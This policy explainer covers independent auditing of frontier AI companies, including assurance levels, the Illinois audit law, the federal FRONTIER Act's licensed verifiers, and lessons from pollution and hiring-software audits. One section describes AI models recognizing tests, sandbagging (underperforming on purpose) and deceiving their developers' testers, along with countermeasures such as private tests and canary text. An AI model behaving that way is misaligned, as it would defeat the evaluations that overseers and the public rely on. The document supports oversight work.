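Under the paper's proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a misleading picture of the rest of the company. An auditor might test a public chatbot while the company uses a more powerful version internally, or approve a model whose safety filter the company later relaxes. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out in small steps when working as an agent. A company might also defend its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

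No audit can rule out every error, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much outsiders can rely on the findings.

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | What it could miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Possible already |
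| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
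| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor runs some tests but accepts most of what the company reports about itself. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and asks staff how they really make decisions. This could expose a company that published only its most favourable results.

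An AAL-3 auditor also looks for concealment and can examine anything in the company. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined organization is trying to cheat. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need this level of certainty to verify an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into this scheme. Judging whether senior staff have real authority seems to require the interviews and decision records of AAL-2, but an auditor could complete the audit without running even the model tests of AAL-1. Readers will have to read each report's methods section to learn how much the auditor checked. Requiring reports to state the assurance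 level would make this easier.

### The audits so far

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. The best assessments reached AAL-1, which resembles the outside testing AI companies already use, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, which anyone can download.

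Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence for letting outsiders test models, but weaker evidence for checking a company's compliance records.

Full trial audits are harder to find. AVERI was planning pilots when it launched in January 2026 (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*), but it does not appear to have published the results of a completed one. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins, to find and fix problems early.

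The six companies that signed the White House's September commitment have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards exist.

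### There is no settled standard

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for checking financial statements, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same company and disagree about whether it "substantially complied".

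The paper proposes stable goals with methods that can change as AI does. Auditors would write down their tests and success criteria before seeing any results, which would make it harder to explain away a bad result. They would also document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has produced a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as independence, access and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

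Standards of this kind improve the auditor's conduct, but they don't determine how safe a model has to be. One proposal is for governments to set a maximum level of risk in particular areas and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. Legislators would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they have so far mostly left to the companies. They can't easily avoid that decision by writing a very detailed checklist, because companies may learn to satisfy the checklist without reducing the danger.

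### Few people can do the work

A good audit team needs to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and some audits also need specialists in fields such as biological weapons. Few organizations have all these people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor assemble a team and take responsibility for the whole audit. For example, a large accounting firm could check records and interview managers while a specialist group tests the models. They also recommend training academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income.

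Many of the people best qualified to conduct audits own shares in AI companies. The paper proposes barring a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Illinois similarly prohibits financial interests between the developer and the auditing firm, but only requires individual team members' conflicts to be disclosed in the report.

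Auditors may also fear lawsuits. A small firm that publishes an honest but damaging finding could face a claim from a company worth hundreds of times more, so it may avoid auditing the riskiest developers. The paper supports limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, which the Illinois Act does not provide. It also warns against protection so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer would be liable for harm.

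The shortage would be much worse if every business that used AI needed a frontier audit. The Illinois thresholds should keep the number of audits small, though each may need people the developers also want to hire.

### The auditor needs to see secrets

Auditors cannot verify much if they see only what is safe to publish, but each outsider who sees model weights or details of security weaknesses adds to the risk of a leak.

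Other industries have ways to protect confidential information. Before a merger, companies sometimes let a small "clean team" study confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and keep that team away from commercial decisions. An AI auditor could similarly work on the developer's premises or on a computer that the developer monitors. Auditors could also divide the work so that no one person sees every secret.

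Technical tools may eventually help protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests during an audit. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested one such tool with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but it has so far worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

The security rules in Illinois could make an audit less reliable. If a developer forbids notes and copies, the auditor may be unable to show later how the evidence led to a conclusion, and another auditor cannot repeat the work. As a compromise, the auditor's notes could stay in a locked archive at the company, where the state could inspect them if a dispute arose.

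A company could also refuse access and cite security as the reason. The paper recommends quick arbitration for such disputes. If the company has no good reason for refusing, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. An Illinois auditor could at least record the refusal in the report.

### Models change after the audit

An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's management structure than its models. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko observes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In the example above, the auditor delivers a report in September 2029. If the company lets its model control users' computers in October, the published report may be out of date, and the next audit could be many months away.

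Brundage and colleagues propose auditing different parts of the company on different schedules. Auditors would study governance and safety culture once or twice a year, do an extra review after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the model's daily behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse if the company materially changed the system. At AAL-2, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

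It is hard to decide which changes are material. Developers adjust their models often, and a small change to a filter can matter more than the release of a new version. Auditors could not keep up if every adjustment triggered a review. Illinois requires a public report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, but the developer writes the report itself and does not have to wait for an auditor.

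### Models may recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. It might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would otherwise ignore. A developer can also unintentionally include the test questions in the training data, and the model can then learn the right answers without becoming safer.

The paper proposes keeping the tests private so that they don't end up in training data. Developers would promise not to view, store or train on the questions and answers without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive pieces of text in a test and later check whether a model had learned them. In the EU, officials can require a provider to switch off its logging during an evaluation, but an Illinois auditor has no explicit right to do this.

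Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose during testing, is harder to deal with. Auditors can make tests resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, and at AAL-2 they can examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging. These methods reduce the chance of a false result, but they cannot prove that a model will behave the same way after release.

If a model deceived the company's own testers, the compliance records will show a successful test. An auditor who reads only those records may correctly report that the company followed its plan and still miss the deception.

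## Who would license and supervise the auditors?

No federal agency supervises the people who audit AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would give this job to the Commerce Department. The department would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers' safety practices. It would also have to revoke the license of an IVO that approved a model with inadequate safeguards.

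The bill, H.R. 9925, may soon lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it is not enacted before the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed six sponsors and no action since the bill's referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17.

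### Regulation as a market

The bill's approach resembles one that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would decide what the oversight must achieve and license the regulators, which would choose their own methods and compete for customers.

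A government could set a limit on the chance that a model helps an amateur make a dangerous virus. One private regulator might run laboratory trials with volunteers, while another might examine the model's internals. If the second method works as well and costs half as much, companies can switch to it without waiting for legislators to change the law. Private regulators can also pay experts more than a ministry can.

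Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law. The approach works only if the government can tell a good verifier from a lenient one, because otherwise companies have an incentive to hire the most lenient.

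### The audit and the assessment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties for three sizes of company. Anyone who trains a frontier model must report serious incidents and publish information about each new model. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has done so. A very large developer must also have a licensed IVO judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

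| | Yearly compliance audit | Ongoing adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large developers: over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Very large developers: over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
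| Who does the work | A competent third party, which needs no license | A licensed IVO |
| How often it reports | Once a year | At least every six months |
| When it starts | One year after the bill becomes law | Up to one year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with room for a client |

A company would need these checks only if it met both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending would need a compliance audit, although its revenue is far below the $500 million a year that triggers one in Illinois. But a laboratory that had spent $8 billion and sold almost nothing would need neither check. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if cheaper training methods let smaller companies build equally dangerous models.

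The compliance audit closely follows the one Illinois has enacted, though the federal bill would also give the auditor a right to question staff and examine systems. Nobody would license this auditor. The bill would therefore require a developer that is large but not very large to hire an auditor, but would not appoint anyone to supervise the auditor's work.

The bill does more about weak safety plans. Within 180 days, Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for every plan, and it would then review those requirements each year. A company whose plan promised only that senior staff would discuss a danger might then be breaking the law even before an audit.

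### Getting a license

An organization that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan to Commerce. The plan has to describe:

- the tests, measurements and methods it will use to assess a developer
- how it will recommend corrective action and check that the developer takes it
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- the qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors it will use

The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Commerce's rules would require it to report its funding sources and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Commerce still has to work out what independence means for an organization whose main customers are AI companies. It could easily write a ban on owning shares in a client, but it would find it harder to deal with an IVO that gets 60 percent of its income from one developer and would have to dismiss half its staff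 if that developer left.

Before granting a license, the official in charge must find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach the required standard. Taken literally, this requirement is nearly impossible to meet, because no known method can rule out hidden dangerous abilities in a model. Officials would probably read the phrase more loosely and ask whether the methods are the best available. Panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could advise them.

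### Losing a license

Commerce's rules must require the department to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it was no longer independent. The department would also have to revoke the license if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete or if the IVO failed in its other duties under the bill.

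The most unusual ground for revocation is that models an IVO has verified do not reach the required level of safety. The IVO then loses its license unless it can show that the developer was to blame. Suppose an IVO approves a developer's defences against misuse for hacking, and Commerce later finds them inadequate. To keep its license, the IVO must prove that it had already reported the weakness and recommended a fix that would have worked, and that the problem persisted because the developer did not make the fix.

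This gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news. It may also encourage defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness, so that the IVO can later show it gave a warning. The threat of losing a license is credible only if other IVOs can take over the work. If Commerce had licensed only two IVOs and revoked one license, half the industry might need a new assessor at once. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing body, would report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they have remained.

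### What an IVO can see and what happens to its findings

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. The developer can impose security rules on the IVO only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored, but it can forbid the compliance auditor to take notes or copies. The IVO must describe in its report any serious limit on what it could examine. The IVO also assesses models that only the developer's own staff use.

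Each assessment then follows a fixed timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends Commerce its response together with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

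Illinois officials see only a redacted audit report, but federal officials could ask for the complete IVO report and the evidence behind it. If new information shows that an earlier approval no longer holds, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat a surprising result or examine a model after a serious incident.

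The bill is less clear about whether the developer has to fix anything. It refers to "corrective action obligations", but specifically requires the company only to describe the actions it has taken or intends to take. A developer could answer on time that it will study the problem for a year. Even if the IVO replied that this was inadequate, the bill sets no explicit fine for ignoring the recommendation itself. Commerce might add a penalty in its rules, but a company would probably challenge one that the statute did not clearly authorize.

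Germer (2026) makes a different objection in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article in a trade publication. He calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires the developer and the IVO to keep the assessment reports and supporting material for five years. But it does not specify what a developer must record while training a model, so an IVO investigating a failed test may find that nobody logged the training information it needs.

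### Can an auditor decide what risk is acceptable?

The whole assessment depends on how "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is defined. Safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $30 billion a year, and the main danger is an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, within the range US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the attack would cost $1 trillion.

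| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Benefits outweigh risk |
| 1 in 50 | $20 billion | Benefits outweigh risk |
| 1 in 20 | $50 billion | Risk outweighs benefits |

The result depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody knows how to estimate well for an event that has never happened. Two competent IVOs could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of 50. Another concern is that the model in the second row passes even though it has a 2 percent chance each year of killing 100,000 people, many of whom may never have used it. A more profitable model could pass with an even higher risk.

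The test also fails to compare the cost of a further safeguard with its effect. If a $1 million filter would halve the risk of an attack, a sensible regulator would want the developer to install it, but the definition, read literally, does not require the filter if the model's benefits already outweigh its risk.

An IVO would also need economists as well as safety specialists. The economists would have to decide, for instance, whether to credit a new model with all the medical research it assists, or only with what researchers could not have done using a competitor's model.

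The test still has some use, because a rule that considered only the risk might let a remote danger keep a model that could speed up vaccine research off the market. Some cases are also clear under any plausible estimates, such as that of a model that reliably teaches amateurs to make a biological weapon and has no safeguards. Cases are difficult when the developer has good but imperfect safeguards, and these will probably be the most common.

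Commerce could make the definition more workable through its minimum requirements for assessments. It might set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, or require developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the harm it prevents. An elected government would then be responsible for deciding how much risk the public should bear. If Commerce sets no such standard, each IVO will set its own, and developers can choose the IVO whose standard they prefer.

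### Penalties for developers and IVOs

A developer that breaks the transparency and audit rules or the main assessment duties could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. So a very large developer that went 90 days without a required IVO could owe $90 million. But for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, each day's penalty would equal only about ten minutes of sales. A court order to comply, which the bill also allows, may matter more. Illinois has no similar daily penalty for a missing audit.

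The list of assessment duties that carry this fine seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which places no duty on developers. It leaves out the next subsection, on keeping records, and the duty to show officials the complete report. The government could still seek a court order to enforce the omitted duties.

IVOs face much less legal risk. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything important in a report but sets no fine, so the main sanction is losing its license. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO lied about a model that later caused $2 billion in damage without injuring anyone,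 the owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO.

Some protection is reasonable, but insurers and courts would normally help discipline a careless auditor. The bill removes most of their influence, so Commerce would have to detect bad work itself.

### The power to suspend a model

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power covers all frontier developers, and the Secretary does not need an IVO's referral to use it.

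A provisional order can last 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if each renewal is based on a new finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

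Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company might therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. That is a lot of power for a political appointee, but a court case lasting several months would be too slow to stop a model that was already helping someone attack a power grid.

The bill also makes this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from ad hoc bans. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not others who have already downloaded the model's weights.

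### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a supervisor that is stronger in some respects. The draft has never been formally introduced in Congress, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

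| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who needs a licensed IVO | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Very large developers only |
| Funding | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers | Fees to cover the cost of registering developers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
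| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |
| Effect on state law | Displaces laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Displaces duties on transparency, outside checks and incident reporting, with no end date |

CAISI has experience testing models, but if it became the supervisor, developers might be less open with it because it could also help to penalize them. A separate under secretary would avoid this conflict but would have to build a staff from nothing. The Secretary would appoint the under secretary, who could refuse an IVO a license but could not veto an emergency order.

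The July bill also has a better definition of a reportable incident than California's SB 53. It includes loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Would the bill cancel state laws?

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Much of the California, New York and Illinois legislation covers these subjects. States could still apply general laws, such as the unfair competition law that California is using against OpenAI, and could regulate how businesses use AI.

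The word "new" makes the effect on existing state laws uncertain. It might refer to any duty beyond the federal ones, or only to duties that states create later. If the existing laws lapsed immediately, there could be a gap before the federal duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor start, a year after enactment. The adequacy assessment could start much later. If Congress passed the same text on March 1, 2027, and Commerce licensed the first available IVO in January 2028, very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

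In return, state attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and could sue developers under the federal law, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. The sponsors present a single standard as an advantage for both companies and the public, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). However, a state could no longer require a stricter audit if the federal one proved too weak.

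### California and Virginia

California has already enacted a milder system. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside verification organizations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors had amended the two bills to work together.

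A registry helps companies find credible auditors and helps customers judge whether to trust an audit. An early version of AB 1405 also set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). California could therefore prepare a supply of auditors before it requires frontier developers to hire them. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* quotes Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, who expects companies to value independent verification as a way to show that their safeguards work. Companies that expect to fail verification have the least incentive to seek it.

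Virginia has moved more slowly. Its HB 797 provides for a study of independent verification, so the state does not yet license verifiers.

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, which it defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for an IVO works out to about $3.3 billion a year, so the California bill could cover many more companies.

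*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) lists other additions to SB 53. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a frontier model internally or releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, the bill also lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations.

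If the state assigns evaluators, they do not have to please the developer to keep their jobs. But the state must then find enough good evaluators, and a developer cannot replace an incompetent one. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers every day may also come to see problems the way the engineers do.

If passed in its present form, the FRONTIER Act would probably displace California's embedded evaluators and its faster incident reports. The state's emergency orders might survive, because they do not clearly fall within the three areas the federal bill reserves.

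### Support, objections and the risk of capture

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, announced that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. This support does not commit the company to the emergency powers or to a particular test of acceptable risk.

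In Japan, Google opposed any duty that would apply before a model's release, so it may find it hard to accept an IVO's access during development. An IVO with two competing clients would also learn the trade secrets of both. Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. An IVO charging $5 million a year would cost a developer at the $10 billion threshold about 0.15 percent of its AI spending. That fee is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for their most thorough audits.

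Some critics want more regulation. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the July bill, called it "not perfect" and only a first step.

Capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, could happen if large developers supported expensive rules because smaller rivals could not afford them. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest companies. Mowshowitz similarly defends the California proposals, arguing that they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

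The more serious danger is that developers capture the IVOs. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the federal bill, expects it to cover only a "handful of companies". If six developers share four IVOs, losing one client could ruin an IVO, and every IVO will know which of its competitors is easiest to satisfy. The bill bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result, but it has no equally explicit rule for IVOs and leaves Commerce to address their conflicts of interest.

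How the government rewards private regulators could greatly affect how well they work. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a game-theory model to study regulatory markets and warned against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how closely the regulators were looking, leaving the regulators little reason to improve. They recommended rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward from those that miss something they should have found. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licenses resembles this recommendation, but it depends on Commerce discovering the IVO's mistakes.

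### Staff and money

Commerce would need enough experts to check the IVOs' work. If it supervised five IVOs and 20 large developers, eight of them very large, it would receive at least 16 assessment reports and 20 compliance audits a year. The staffing figures that follow are rough, unofficial estimates.

| Task | Staff |
|---|---|
| Write rules, license IVOs and inspect their work | 25 |
| Read reports and repeat some of the tests | 50 |
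| Receive incident reports day and night | 15 |
| Handle emergency orders, hearings and lawsuits | 20 |
| Security, records and administration | 15 |
| **Total** | **125** |

At $350,000 per person, including benefits and office costs, the staff would cost about $44 million a year. Another $40 million for computing power and secure facilities would bring the total to $84 million. The $100 million a year in the June draft would cover this, but CAISI would also have had to fund its own research, standards and testing from it. For comparison, the compliance and safety teams at the EU's AI Office have 72 people.

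The July bill authorizes no general budget for this work. Its fees cover only the cost of keeping a register of large developers, so Congress would have to fund the rest through a separate spending law. The bill also drops the draft's permission to pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal maximum of roughly $200,000, and an IVO could offer Commerce's best people much more than that.

A shortage of staff would delay the whole system. Commerce would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licenses and changes to models, and it would have to consult the public on each. If the office lacked the staff to process license applications, the duty to hire an IVO would not begin, and even the largest developers could continue without an adequacy assessment.

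## Do audits work when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor?

Auditors often write unreliable reports when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Changing who hires, pays and checks auditors can make their reports much more accurate. The best evidence for this is an experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Illinois nevertheless lets AI developers pick their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers pick among licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs).

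### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state pollution board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to ban auditors for inaccurate reports.

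Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the pollution board over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

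1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

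Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

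Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent when it was only slightly above the limit.

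The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average reduction in pollution. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

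### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because every plant under the new system got all three. The sample was too small to test each one alone.

Pay for accuracy began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. The researchers did not randomize this timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

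Duflo and colleagues expect that some of the changes would have had little effect on their own. An auditor whose work nobody checks can keep a higher fee without auditing more carefully. Repeat checks are a weak incentive if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win their next client. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

False reports were common under the old system even though it already had limits on how long an auditor could keep a client, regular requalification and the threat of a ban, so these safeguards were not enough.

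The researchers estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that the benefits were worth $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over time, for example if auditors began colluding with the people who repeated their readings.

### New York City's law on hiring software

In New York City, most employers that researchers checked had not published a bias audit. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

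For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do that, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. Suppose a bank's software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. The bank might argue that it needs no audit because the recruiter makes the decision. From outside, the bank would look the same as an employer that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law.

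The duty to publish also gave employers a reason to hide bad results. The researchers suspected that employers were posting only favourable audits, because an audit that showed bias could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk a $500 fine rather than publish one.

The city's enforcement did little to expose this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance and the comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints.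 The department has agreed to most of the review's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York's law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it left key terms unclear. The law's record is therefore better evidence about unclear coverage and weak enforcement than about who should pay the auditor.

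### Audits of the largest online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is clearer about who must be audited. Designated online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must each hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are meeting the Act's obligations, such as handling complaints properly and reducing risks to the public. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends improvements unless the opinion is "positive". The company itself must verify that its auditor is capable and independent, under the rules described in EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

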